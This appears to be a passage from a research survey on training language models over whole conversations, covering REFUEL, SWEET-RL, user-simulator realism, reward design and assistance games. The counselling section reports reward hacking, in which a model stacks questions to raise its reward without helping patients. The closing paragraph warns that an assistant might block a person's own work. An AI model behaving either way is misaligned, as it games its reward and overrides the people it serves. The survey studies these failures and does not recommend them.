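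On the first turn, REFUEL scored 4.8 points below the version trained on dataset histories and rewarded only for the last reply. All of REFUEL's advantage came on later turns, so judging only the opening replies would have favored the other version. REFUEL's 8-billion-parameter model clearly lost to the 70-billion-parameter model at the start but beat it at turns four and five.

In a second test, the user's questions came from real dialogues in a fixed order. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons on Anthropic's dialogues and 79.6% on a set of reasoning tasks. The version that trained on its own histories, but only on last replies, won 80.2% and 73.4%. The questions didn't depend on the model's replies, so these gains can't come from drawing out information. They more likely come from earlier replies that improve the model's later ones. Some of the advantage with simulated users may have the same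 source. Neither test measured clarifying questions.

REFUEL also comes with a guarantee. For any rival policy $\pi^*$, at least one of the $K$ rounds produces a policy whose shortfall is at most on the order of

$$\frac{T}{\sqrt K}+T\sqrt{C_h\,C_y\,\epsilon}$$

where $T$ is the number of turns and $\epsilon$ is the average squared error of the fit. $C_h$ and $C_y$ measure how much more often the rival reaches some history, or gives some reply, than the policies in training do. If a good policy asks a certain question 90 times as often as the current model, $C_y$ is at least 90, which multiplies the second term by more than nine. The guarantee is thus weakest for a model that hardly ever asks, as it was for Jiang and colleagues' method.

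### Credit for single turns

REFUEL reruns conversations from the same point, which is easy with a simulated user but impractical with a real one. A developer who has only a log of finished conversations has to infer from the final scores which turns helped.

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tackles this for two collaborative tasks, writing short programs and designing web pages. In the programming task, the user's first message describes a Python function but leaves out details such as how to handle unusual inputs. The model can exchange up to ten messages with a simulated partner, who can see the finished program and explains its behaviour but writes no code. Ten hidden tests then determine whether the model has succeeded.

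The method first trains a critic, a model that scores each turn, on logged conversations. The critic sees the reference program $c$, which the policy never does. Its score for a reply of $L$ tokens is

$$A_\theta(h_t,y_t,c)=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^{l}\mid h_t,y_t^{<l},c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t^{l}\mid h_t,y_t^{<l},c)}$$

where $y_t^l$ is the $l$-th token of the reply and $y_t^{<l}$ is everything before it. Apart from the reference program and the average over tokens, this is the score that DPO derives for a reply. Training takes pairs of conversations about the same task and raises the critic's total over the more successful one relative to its total over the other, using the ordinary loss for reward models.

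The policy then trains with ordinary DPO, one turn at a time, on logged conversations, so nobody has to reply to it at this stage. It writes 16 candidate replies to a logged history, and the critic ranks them. Each training pair consists of a preferred reply from the top half and a rejected one from the bottom half.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Programs that passed every test |
|---|---|
| Answers at once | 6.9% |
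| Talks to the partner, no training | 22.4% |
| Imitates successful conversations | 28.2% |
| DPO on pairs of whole conversations | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference program | 31.2% |

With SWEET-RL, the 8-billion-parameter model passed 40.4%, the same as GPT-4o. The critic's access to the reference program was essential. If the program treats empty lists specially, for example, the critic has reason to rate a question about empty lists highly. Zhou and colleagues also found that the critic needs plenty of data. With 3,000 conversations, SWEET-RL reached 27.6%, behind the 30.6% of DPO on whole conversations, but with 9,000 it was well ahead.

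However, a critic that is given the answer could again reward lucky guesses. If the user meant American football, it might rank "Joe Burrow" above "soccer or American football?", even though the policy could only guess which sport the user meant. It would rank Burrow last for users who meant soccer, but DPO uses only the order within each pair, so this does not necessarily offset the first ranking. The risk is small in this programming task, where guessing every missing detail rarely works, and greater for requests with two or three possible meanings.

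#### Dividing the final score

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, have no critic that sees the solution. A second language model learns to predict the final score from the assistant's words. Its prediction is a sum of log-ratios, one for each token, between this model and a frozen copy. Adding up the tokens in turn $k$ gives a turn score $r_k$. The better of two versions uses these scores to divide the final reward $R$ among the turns:

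$$\tilde r_k=\frac{e^{\,r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,r_j/\tau}}\;R$$

A low temperature $\tau$ gives nearly all the reward to one turn, and a high one splits it almost equally. For example, if $\tau$ is 1, the final reward $R$ is 0.8 and three turns score 1, 0 and 0, the turns receive 0.46, 0.17 and 0.17. If the conversation fails completely and $R$ is 0, every turn receives 0, so a good question gets the same reward as a bad guess.

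Scores for single tokens changed erratically during training, while scores for turns soon settled. To check the turn scores, three experts picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. The learned scores matched 48 of these 64 choices. Random picks would match 16, and Gemini 3 Pro matched 58.

Qwen2.5 3B was trained on new conversations with a simulated user who revealed a mathematics problem bit by bit, asked for a document, or described symptoms. The table compares ways of dividing the final score, all using the RLOO optimiser.

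| Credit for each turn | Mathematics tutoring: accuracy | Document: overlap with target | Medical advice: diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| The full final score | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| A random share | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| A share set by a language model | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| A learned share | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Wang and colleagues report a 34.4% gain over full credit in tutoring, but that figure includes a bonus for brevity. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points, and the model wrote less than half as much.

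In the medical task, giving every turn the full score accounts for about 40 of the 44 points gained. In the programming task, DPO on whole conversations produced 12 of SWEET-RL's 18 points. Conversation-level training therefore provides much of the benefit even without precise credit for each turn. A method can also compare segments of several turns instead of single turns.

### Selected conversations and conversation-level reward models

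*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken et al., 2024) trains a model to ask questions without using reinforcement learning or DPO. GPT-4 writes an ideal answer from a task and a description of the user. Mistral 7B, which isn't given the description, questions a simulated user for up to three turns. It has ten such conversations, and the method keeps the one that makes the ideal answer most probable under the original model. The model is then trained to imitate its own questions from that conversation and an answer it wrote afterwards.

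After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on 72% of tasks. The win rate was 65% or lower when other models played the user. When Andukuri and colleagues trained on the questions alone, the model lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. When they trained on GPT-4's ideal answers, it made up facts about users.

Better questions also helped little when the model answering hadn't learned to use the replies. When the original model answered using the trained model's conversations, it won at most 57% of comparisons. STaR-GATE fixes the number of questions in advance, so it teaches a model what to ask but not whether to ask.

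Several of these methods need a reward model that can judge a whole conversation. In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that standard preference data is poorly suited to training one, because paired conversations usually differ only in the last reply. MUSIC creates pairs that differ over as many as five turns. In the worse conversation, a hidden prompt changes each user message before the assistant reads it, so the reply fits the original message badly. The team added 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B.

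At each of three turns, the reward model picked the best of several candidate replies. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting conversations to those produced using a reward model trained without the extra data. Gemini had also written the new pairs and played the user, which may have favored the new reward model. Li and colleagues did not train a policy with it. Its training pairs also contain replies that are bad in themselves, turn after turn, so it may learn to add up visible faults without learning that a modest question can improve the conversation later.

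### What each method needs

All seven methods used simulated users. SWEET-RL needs them only to collect its data, and it could use logs of real conversations instead if each had a final score and a reference solution. The other policy-training methods need a partner who can respond to the model's new replies, except for the offline versions of CollabLLM, which learn from conversations simulated beforehand.

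| Method | Simulated user | Final score | Extra model to train | Fresh conversations while the policy trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM | GPT-4o-mini | Task result, length and a judge's rating | No separate reward model | Only in the online versions |
| MTPO | A small fine-tuned model | A choice between two conversations | A preference model and a value network | Yes, two for each opening |
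| REFUEL | Llama 3.1 70B | An existing reward model | None | Yes, in every round |
| SWEET-RL | Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen2-VL 72B, for data collection | Hidden tests, or similarity to a target page | A critic that sees the reference solution | No |
| Implicit turn-wise rewards | Qwen2.5 14B | Task result | A model that predicts the result, plus a value network with PPO | Yes |
| STaR-GATE | Mixtral 8x7B | Probability of an ideal answer | None | Yes, in every round |
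| MUSIC | Gemini 1.5 Pro, for data collection | None; it produces a model that gives one | The reward model itself | Not applicable |

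## Single-turn and conversation-level training compared

A developer with a working RLHF pipeline needs to know whether conversation-level training would improve on it enough to justify building a simulated user. Few studies so far can show this, because most lack a well-matched single-turn baseline. CollabLLM's user study had none. In an appendix to their work on user simulators, Suh and colleagues provide a closer match by training one more assistant a single reply at a time, with the same judges, scoring rubric and optimiser as the others.

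Every assistant began as Qwen2.5 3B and trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For single-turn training, the team made a separate prompt from each user message and the conversation before it. The assistant wrote the next reply, two language models scored it for helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the episode ended. For conversation-level training, the assistant talked to a simulated user for up to five turns before the two models gave the whole conversation one score.

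The team used two kinds of simulated user, both versions of Qwen2.5 14B. Role-playing simulators were ordinary chat models instructed to act like a user. The other kind was a model trained to predict real users' messages from WildChat.

The single-turn training here took more account of the later conversation than most does, because the judges' rubric includes a summary of the user's goal that another model wrote after reading the whole original conversation. A judge could therefore know that a user who asked about "football" meant the American game, even if the user said so only later. A clarifying question would still get a low mark, because judges using the rubric look for enough information to solve the user's problem.

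### The benchmark and the simulated conversations

WildBench, the main test, consists of 1,024 real conversation histories. The assistant writes only the final reply, and three other language models check it against about eleven requirements for that conversation. The table shows how often the single-turn assistant met more requirements than each rival, with ties counting as half a win.

| Rival assistant | Win rate of the single-turn assistant |
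|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.9% |
| Trained with a role-playing simulator | 63.0% |
| The same, with real opening messages | 57.3% |
| The same, with real openings and varied personas | 57.9% |
| Trained with the simulator that learned from real users | 49.3% |

Conversation-level training did worse than single-turn training with every role-playing simulator, and at best matched it when the simulator had learned from real users. Adding a simulated user to training can therefore produce a worse assistant than training on real conversation histories without a simulator.

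Suh and colleagues point out that WildBench favours the single-turn assistant because the test has the same form as that assistant's training. WildBench is also static, so it gives no credit for good questions earlier in the conversation. The team therefore had the assistants hold whole conversations with five simulated users. The table gives the judges' scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

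| Simulated user in the test | Starting model | Single-turn training | Trained with varied personas | Trained with the simulator that learned from real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing, real openings | 63.3 | 85.3 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-playing, varied personas | 63.1 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| Learned from real users | 60.9 | 80.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
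| Learned from other, mostly later conversations | 61.1 | 80.9 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Conversation-level training with the more realistic simulator scored highest in every row, 0.9 to 2.2 points above single-turn training. Single-turn training still achieved 91% to 96% of that improvement over the starting model. In this setting, most of the improvement didn't depend on a reward for later turns.

This test favors the conversation-level assistants, the opposite of WildBench's bias, because it uses the kind of conversation and score they were trained on. The differences are larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test conversations. However, the team appears to have trained each assistant only once, and another training run could have changed the scores by a point or two.

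The result also doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon. The single-turn assistant learned from real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and the other from its own conversations with mostly simulated users, so the two differed in user realism, covariate shift and horizon. Gao and colleagues separated the last two and found that they mattered about equally. For future work, Suh and colleagues suggest starting from a real conversation history and simulating only the next few turns. That would limit the simulator's mistakes, but an assistant trained to look only one or two turns ahead may not learn the value of a question that helps later.

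A larger simulator might have broken the tie on WildBench. The single-turn assistant met 61.0% of the requirements, and the assistant trained with the 14-billion-parameter simulator met 61.5%. An assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter simulator that had also learned from real users met 64.8%. Suh and colleagues didn't compare that assistant directly with the single-turn one, but its score is the best sign in their study that conversation-level training could do better even on a test that favours single-turn training. Larger role-playing simulators brought no clear improvement.

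None of these scores measures how many clarifying questions an assistant asked or whether it asked them at the right time. An assistant could have become better at interaction without scoring much higher, or scored higher just by writing clearer replies.

### What people preferred

For the study with 283 people, Suh and colleagues asked each participant to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants. Both replied to every message. The participant picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from it for at least five turns.

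| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator against starting model | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Simulator that learned from real users against starting model | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Simulator that learned from real users against role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The study did not include the single-turn assistant, so it can't show whether people prefer conversation-level training to single-turn training. On WildBench, the single-turn assistant and the one trained with the more realistic simulator beat the starting model by almost the same margin (67.9% and 68.4%), so people might well have liked them equally.

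The study also used the simplest of the three role-playing simulators. Training with the simulator that had real openings and varied personas had produced a better assistant on WildBench, and that assistant might also have beaten the starting model when tested with people.

Choosing between replies one at a time also hides much of the value of a good question. Suppose one assistant asks who will read the blog post and the other writes a draft. If the participant picks the question, they answer it and both assistants can use the answer, but the assistant that asked gets no credit for improving the other's next reply. If the participant picks the draft, the question goes unanswered. Participants judged each reply much as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, before they knew how it would affect the rest of the conversation.

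Participants had also answered questions about their plans, including who the audience was, before the conversation started, which may have left the assistants less to ask about. In the published examples of their explanations, participants mention structure, length, simplicity and a personal tone, but nobody mentions a question. However, the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator tended to win more often in later turns, which is consistent with better use of the conversation.

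These results all come from small assistants. The team repeated the WildBench comparison of simulators with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and got the same ranking. But a current commercial model starts out much better at conversation, and might gain less from either kind of training or learn more from a reward at the end of a conversation.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

An assistant can do well with the simulator used in its training without becoming much better at conversation. In the study by Suh and colleagues, training with the simplest role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points when it talked to that simulator, but by only 12 points when it talked to the simulator that had learned from real users. Earlier studies that tested an assistant with the same kind of simulator it had trained with may therefore have overstated its progress.

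*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline bookings and shop orders for a customer. A language model normally plays the customer, but in this study 451 people took that role in 165 tasks. The team then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators, keeping GPT-5.2 as the agent.

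The index measures how closely simulated users resemble real ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. It averages six measures: how users write, how they share information, how they clarify, how they react to problems, how often the agent succeeds with them, and how they rate the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

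Simulated customers were mostly easier to serve than real people. Some gave their name, email address and order number all at once, where a person might just write that they needed help with a return. People wrote short messages 29% of the time, while GPT-4o playing a customer did so only 1% of the time. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and a higher share with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

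How much information customers volunteer affects training as well as testing. If an agent practises with customers who give their order numbers unprompted, it seldom needs to ask for them, so even a reward for the whole conversation does little to teach it to ask.

#### Whether learning from real users solves the problem

Zhou and colleagues also tested four models built specifically to simulate users or sound human, and all four scored below the best general-purpose models. One of them, UserLM-8B, was trained on WildChat user data with the same recipe that Suh and colleagues used, but it scored only 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

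The tasks are very different, which may explain why these results seem to conflict. A WildChat user can ask for almost anything, whereas a τ-bench customer must follow detailed instructions and remember particular facts. Suh and colleagues expected their simulator to have trouble with τ-bench for this reason. A simulator can also be useful for training without resembling people in every respect. Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of resemblance with the quality of the resulting assistants. Measures such as the typical length of a user's message roughly tracked quality, but word length and capitalisation did not.

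A later experiment suggests that the benefit of learning from real users may be smaller, even in ordinary chat. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with different simulators and tested it on WildBench. The assistant met 28.8% of the requirements before training, 39.8% after training with a prompted simulator, and 40.6% after training with a simulator that had learned from real users. The same external judge supplied the reward in both cases. Learning from real users therefore added 0.8 points, compared with about 5 points in the closest comparison by Suh and colleagues, which used an assistant of the same size.

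Naous and colleagues used simulators with only 4 billion parameters, which may explain part of the difference. They also rewarded the average score of the replies, while Suh and colleagues used a single score for the whole conversation. Their experiment has no single-turn assistant for comparison, so most of the 11-point improvement could come from practising with any reasonable judge.

#### Whether the final reward matches the user's experience

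In τ-bench, a program scores a finished conversation 1 if the database ends up in the expected state and 0 otherwise. Zhou and colleagues found that people considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0. Of those that scored 1, people judged a third unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Some of the errors may be the customers' rather than the program's, because customers can't see the database and may have believed an agent that wrongly told them it had made a change. But the score also reduces correct refusals and failed bookings to pass or fail, and doesn't measure how much effort the conversation took. A longer horizon only spreads this score, with any errors, over more turns.

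### Users who leave things out

If simulated customers are too forthcoming, an obvious remedy is to train with ones who say less. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Not Every User Says It All* by hiding sentences from the agent. A simulated user wrote a normal reply, and each sentence then had a fixed chance of being replaced by a marker for inaudible speech. The simulated user still had all the information and acted as if the agent had received its full reply, so only the agent had to cope with the missing details.

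The team trained Qwen3.5 models on shop orders and on bookings for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. They used a reward for the whole conversation and GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model completed.

| Users during training | Orders, complete replies | Orders, 40% hidden | Bookings, complete replies | Bookings, 40% hidden |
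|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Complete replies | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 40% hidden | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Training with incomplete replies didn't make the model better at handling them. Any gain on bookings was within random variation, and on orders the model did worse with complete replies. Mixing complete and incomplete replies, or gradually hiding more sentences, didn't reliably help either. Three training runs with identical settings differed by as much as 6.1 points, so small differences between single runs elsewhere may also be random.

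A prompt that warned the agent about incomplete replies made it ask questions five times as often after a hidden sentence, but success rose or fell by less than two points. Bao and colleagues then tested the effect of a well-timed question at 150 moments when a needed detail appeared to have been lost. Restoring the user's original reply raised success by 11 points. Asking the user once to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% in the 105 cases the team confirmed. Asking whenever anything was hidden recovered only 12%.

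Models seem to struggle to recognise which missing detail matters. A reward for the whole conversation teaches this imprecisely, because GRPO gives every turn the same credit, whether it asked for the missing date or repeated a failed search.

Bao and colleagues therefore had the agent write a short private note before each action, recording what the task required, what was still missing and what it had tried. Their method, STAGPO, uses these notes to find turns from different conversations that reached the same situation. Leaving out a cap on extreme values, the credit for turn $t$ of conversation $i$ is

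$$A_{i,t}=A_i+\frac{\gamma^{\,T_i-t}R_i-\bar G}{\sigma}$$

Here $A_i$ is the ordinary credit for the whole conversation, $R_i$ is its final reward and $T_i$ is its last turn. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.95, so slower successes count for less. $\bar G$ is the average discounted reward from the same situation, and $\sigma$ is the spread of final rewards for the task. If two conversations reach a point where only the date is missing, and the model succeeds in the one where it asks for the date but fails in the other, the question gets extra credit.

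With 40% of sentences hidden, the 2-billion-parameter model completed 76.8% of bookings after STAGPO training, compared with 72.0% after GRPO. Both versions had trained with incomplete replies. STAGPO began with a little fine-tuning on the model's own successful conversations, but that can't explain its lead, since GRPO with the same preparation reached only 62.5%. Writing the notes without using them to assign credit didn't help. For the larger model on shop orders, STAGPO beat the next best method by just one point.

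Bao and colleagues did not compare their model with one trained on single turns, so they don't show that single-turn training would have done as well. They do show that a conversation-level reward and users who need to be questioned are not enough by themselves. Their setting is also easier than real life in one way, because the agent can see that something is missing, whereas a person who forgets to mention a date gives no sign of the omission.

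### Trying again after a wrong answer

In mathematics, some conversation-level training uses a much simpler partner, a program that checks the model's answer and tells the model to try again if it is wrong. *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared this with single-turn training for Qwen2.5 3B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Despite the title, no people gave feedback during training.

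When the models had up to eight turns to find the answer, both kinds of training gave similar results. Without feedback, the model that had trained over several turns was clearly worse. Two of the three training schemes gave it the same reward whether it was right immediately or after several failures, so it had little reason to get the first answer right. The third scheme used the reward

$$r=\frac{1}{\log_2(t+1)}$$

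where $t$ is the number of turns needed. A correct first answer earns 1, a second 0.63 and a third 0.5. This narrowed the gap, for much the same reason that a cost for each exchange discourages needless questions.

Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model to use one to five attempts, and told it how many remained. On five harder benchmarks, a second attempt raised its accuracy from 45.6% to 52.5%. A model with ordinary single-turn training improved only from 42.3% to 43.2%.

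The model that had practised retrying was also slightly better on its first attempt, but the evidence for this is weak, because it was ahead on two small sets of competition problems, AIME and AMC, and behind on two of the larger sets. The improvement on the second attempt is much more convincing.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues compared eight turns with feedback against eight separate attempts without it, but they report turning off the randomness in the model's word choice during testing. If that applied to the separate attempts, they would have been almost identical, and the comparison was effectively between eight turns and one. The single-turn model's similar scores on the two tests would then mean that it gained little from being told to try again, as Chung and colleagues found. The other model would have learned to use feedback but lost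 some accuracy on its first answer, so the two models scored about the same after eight turns.

Neither study provides much evidence about clarifying questions, because the problems were complete from the start and the feedback indicated only that an answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks with complete information. Learning to retry is closer to repair, and Chung and colleagues give a reason to train that skill over more than one turn, at least if the model will get a second chance.

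### When the reward favours too many questions

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* reports a counselling experiment in which single-turn training led the model to ask more questions, although critics usually expect such training to suppress them. The experiment trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the counsellor's next reply, using a reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. The team tracked the Qwen model's progress on MindEval, a test in which it counsels simulated patients for ten turns and another model rates the conversation from 1 to 6.

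During single-turn training, the reward kept rising, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The model had learned habits that raised the reward without helping the patient, a problem known as reward hacking. These habits included asking two or more separate questions in a single reply and offering the patient a menu of topics. About 60% of replies also came to begin with "Okay".

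In one example, a patient said he had met his wife after her dentist's appointment and they had eaten ice cream. The model asked what she had been like on their first date, which he had not mentioned, and then whether he would rather discuss his family or something else. The reply contained plenty of questions, but they made little use of what he had said.

The team then tried training over several turns. The model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and its reward was their average score. The reward model's input now included the counsellor's earlier replies, so it could have penalized the repetition, but this change didn't prevent the problem. MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and stacked questions and menus of options appeared again.

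This was only partly conversation-level training. Training credited each reply for the rewards of later ones, but the judge still scored replies one by one and never assessed whether the patient was better off at the end. The experiment shows that a longer horizon doesn't fix a faulty reward, but it didn't test a reward based on the patient's outcome.

Counselling is also an unusual case, because asking questions is a large part of the job and psychologists may reasonably prefer replies that include them. A reward model could learn that preference too broadly and score a reply with three questions above a reply with one. But in UltraFeedback, questions were less common in the preferred replies. Whether single-turn rewards encourage or discourage questions therefore depends on the preference comparisons used in training.

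The remedy that worked best in this experiment helped in both single-turn and multi-turn training. Every few steps, another language model looked for habits that the reward seemed to be encouraging and wrote penalties for them. With these penalties, single-turn training ended with a MindEval score of 3.80 instead of 3.37. The penalties covered about twenty habits at once, so the improvement can't be credited to fewer stacked questions alone. Retraining the reward model on examples of the bad habits was less successful, because the counselling model developed new ones.

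## Working with partners in shared tasks

In most of the training described so far, the model does all the work while the other party talks. In a shared task, the partner also acts. A colleague editing the same document, or another agent changing the same program, may do something quite different from what the model suggested. The broadest criticism of preference tuning is that it neglects this kind of coordination.

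### Advice that a group reinterprets

Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) state the charge mathematically in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*. Their model advises a group solving a puzzle but doesn't supply answers. When members hold contradictory beliefs, it prompts them to slow down and check their reasoning, and the group then decides how to respond.

The usual decision process lets the model choose a reply and the user react to it. Nath and colleagues use a variant, the modified-action Markov decision process, with an extra step between the choice and its effect. Let $\pi^I(a'\mid s)$ be the probability that the adviser gives advice $a'$ after dialogue $s$, and $\pi^C(a\mid s,a')$ the probability that the group turns this advice into $a$. The advice that takes effect then follows the distribution

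$$P_A(a\mid s)=\sum_{a'}\pi^I(a'\mid s)\,\pi^C(a\mid s,a')$$

The theorem concerns DPO and IPO (identity preference optimisation), a relative of DPO that doesn't assume a hidden score behind each preference. Either method trains the adviser towards

$$\pi^I(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\,Q^I(s,a)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\,Q^I(s,a')/\beta}}$$

where $Q^I$ is the optimal Q-value in the process without the extra step. The group's behaviour, $\pi^C$, appears nowhere in it. In words, training finds the best adviser for a group that takes every piece of advice exactly as given, and guarantees nothing for a group that doesn't.

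One of the puzzles shows how this could go wrong. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and the group must decide which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could. Suppose the group has settled on A and 4, and the adviser can say either "check the 7" or "check the 7 and leave the 4 alone". The short version is worth 1 if the group understands it, and the longer one is worth 0.9. But 60% of the time, the group responds to the short version by turning over A, 4 and 7, which is worth 0. The short version is then worth only 0.4 on average, but an adviser trained as if its words took effect unchanged would still choose it over the longer one.

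However, losing a guarantee doesn't mean performing badly, and better labels can restore much of what is lost. If a judge scores each piece of advice by what the group does with it, the score becomes

$$\tilde Q(s,a')=\sum_a \pi^C(a\mid s,a')\,Q(s,a)$$

In the example, this gives 0.4 and 0.9, so ordinary DPO would learn to prefer the longer advice. The group's reinterpretation is then part of how a partner reacts, which a Q-value already averages over. This works only while the group stays the same, so an adviser trained on labels from attentive partners may still do badly with stubborn ones.

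#### Cards and blocks

To create training data, Nath and colleagues had GPT-4o play both the adviser and the group. At each turn, it wrote several candidate pieces of advice, responded to each as the group, and rated the advice from 1 to 10 for its effect on progress. The highest- and lowest-rated advice formed a preference pair. The labels therefore already reflected one reaction by the group, as Zhang and colleagues' double-turn labels do.

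The team trained Llama 3 8B on this data in six ways. Two were forms of imitation, supervised fine-tuning on good advice and behaviour cloning, which also gave the model a description of the group's disagreement. The others were PPO, DPO, IPO and the team's own method, the Frictional Agent Alignment Framework (FAAF). FAAF compares the two pieces of advice in each pair once with the description and once without it.

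Each adviser then took part in 50 ten-turn dialogues for each task, with separate copies of GPT-4o-mini playing the group members. In a second version, the group members were prompted to acknowledge the advice but not act on it. The table gives results for the card puzzle. Partial credit counts each correct decision to turn or leave a type of card.

| Training of the adviser | Fully right, ordinary group | Fully right, resisting group | Partial credit, ordinary group | Partial credit, resisting group |
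|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.5% | 28.3% | 80.6% | 70.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 36.9% | 47.4% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| PPO | 40.9% | 38.2% | 76.7% | 76.3% |
| DPO | 41.8% | 42.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |
| IPO | 35.2% | 39.1% | 82.5% | 77.4% |
| FAAF | 48.5% | 52.6% | 85.1% | 84.4% |

In the other task, three partners use a balance scale to work out the weights of five coloured blocks. At first they know only that the red block weighs 10 grams. GPT-4o counted how many statements about the weights the group had agreed on by the end, and calculated the average share of those statements that were wrong.

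| Training of the adviser | Agreed statements, ordinary group | Agreed statements, resisting group | Wrong, ordinary group | Wrong, resisting group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.3 | 3.9 | 12.4% | 9.9% |
| Behaviour cloning | 5.2 | 4.2 | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| PPO | 3.8 | 5.2 | 7.0% | 13.4% |
| DPO | 5.7 | 5.8 | 16.6% | 8.4% |
| IPO | 3.8 | 4.2 | 14.0% | 6.2% |
| FAAF | 5.1 | 8.3 | 7.1% | 7.8% |

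FAAF did best in the card task. In the block task, ordinary groups advised by the DPO model agreed on slightly more than groups advised by FAAF, but more than twice as large a share of what they agreed on was wrong. Nath and colleagues see this as premature consensus, which could plausibly result from training an adviser to give advice that looks helpful immediately.

The results give weaker support to the theorem. If DPO and IPO suffer because they ignore reinterpretation, advisers trained with them should do worse with a group that resists. With such a group, their partial credit on the cards fell by four or five points, but their share of fully correct solutions rose slightly, and their groups made about half as many errors on the blocks. FAAF's loss doesn't contain $\pi^C$ either, so its lead is better evidence for the value of paying attention to disagreements than for the value of modelling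 how partners reinterpret advice.

FAAF's lead on the card task is also less certain than it looks. The paper reports standard errors of about one percentage point, apparently assuming that results from the same dialogue are independent. FAAF beat DPO by seven to ten points, but with only 50 dialogues, the true standard error could be as high as seven.

All the partners were simulated, and the only human participants were two students who checked a sample of GPT-4o's preferences. The team also didn't train an adviser on the outcome of whole dialogues, so the study can't show whether a longer horizon would have helped. It does show that preference tuning doesn't always produce a worse adviser than imitation. In the card task, DPO with labels that rewarded the group's progress beat supervised fine-tuning on both measures with both kinds of group.

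### Assistance games

RLHF treats a person as a source of scores. An assistance game treats the person as a second player who acts in the same world as the assistant. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows the goal it depends on. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the quantity to maximise as

$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_1+\gamma\,r_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}\,r_T\big]$$

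Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the human and the assistant, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $r_t=R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)$ is the reward they share at step $t$. The reward depends on the state of the world, $s_t$, their actions, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$, and the goal, $\theta$. The human's policy can depend on the goal, but the assistant has to infer the goal from what the human does.

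An assistant that plays this game well has a reason to find out what the person wants, because a wrong guess hurts both of them. It gains nothing from merely looking helpful, since the reward depends on the person's real goal, not their approval. But the developer needs a model of how people act and a way to make decisions while the goal is uncertain. Earlier work managed this only in toy problems with about ten possible goals.

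#### Building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues' test is a simplified version of the video game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person sees the plan of a house and builds it from ten types of block in a grid of 1,100 locations. The assistant can also place and break blocks, but it doesn't see the plan. The reward is 1 for an action that brings the building closer to the plan and −1 for one that takes it further away.

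Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, using a simulated builder in place of a person. PPO optimised the shared reward over the whole episode, as critics of single-turn training would want, but the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, and much of the reward came from the builder's actions rather than its own. The best of many variants built 7% of the house. It was rewarded only for its own blocks, which they warn could be dangerous because such an assistant might stop the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

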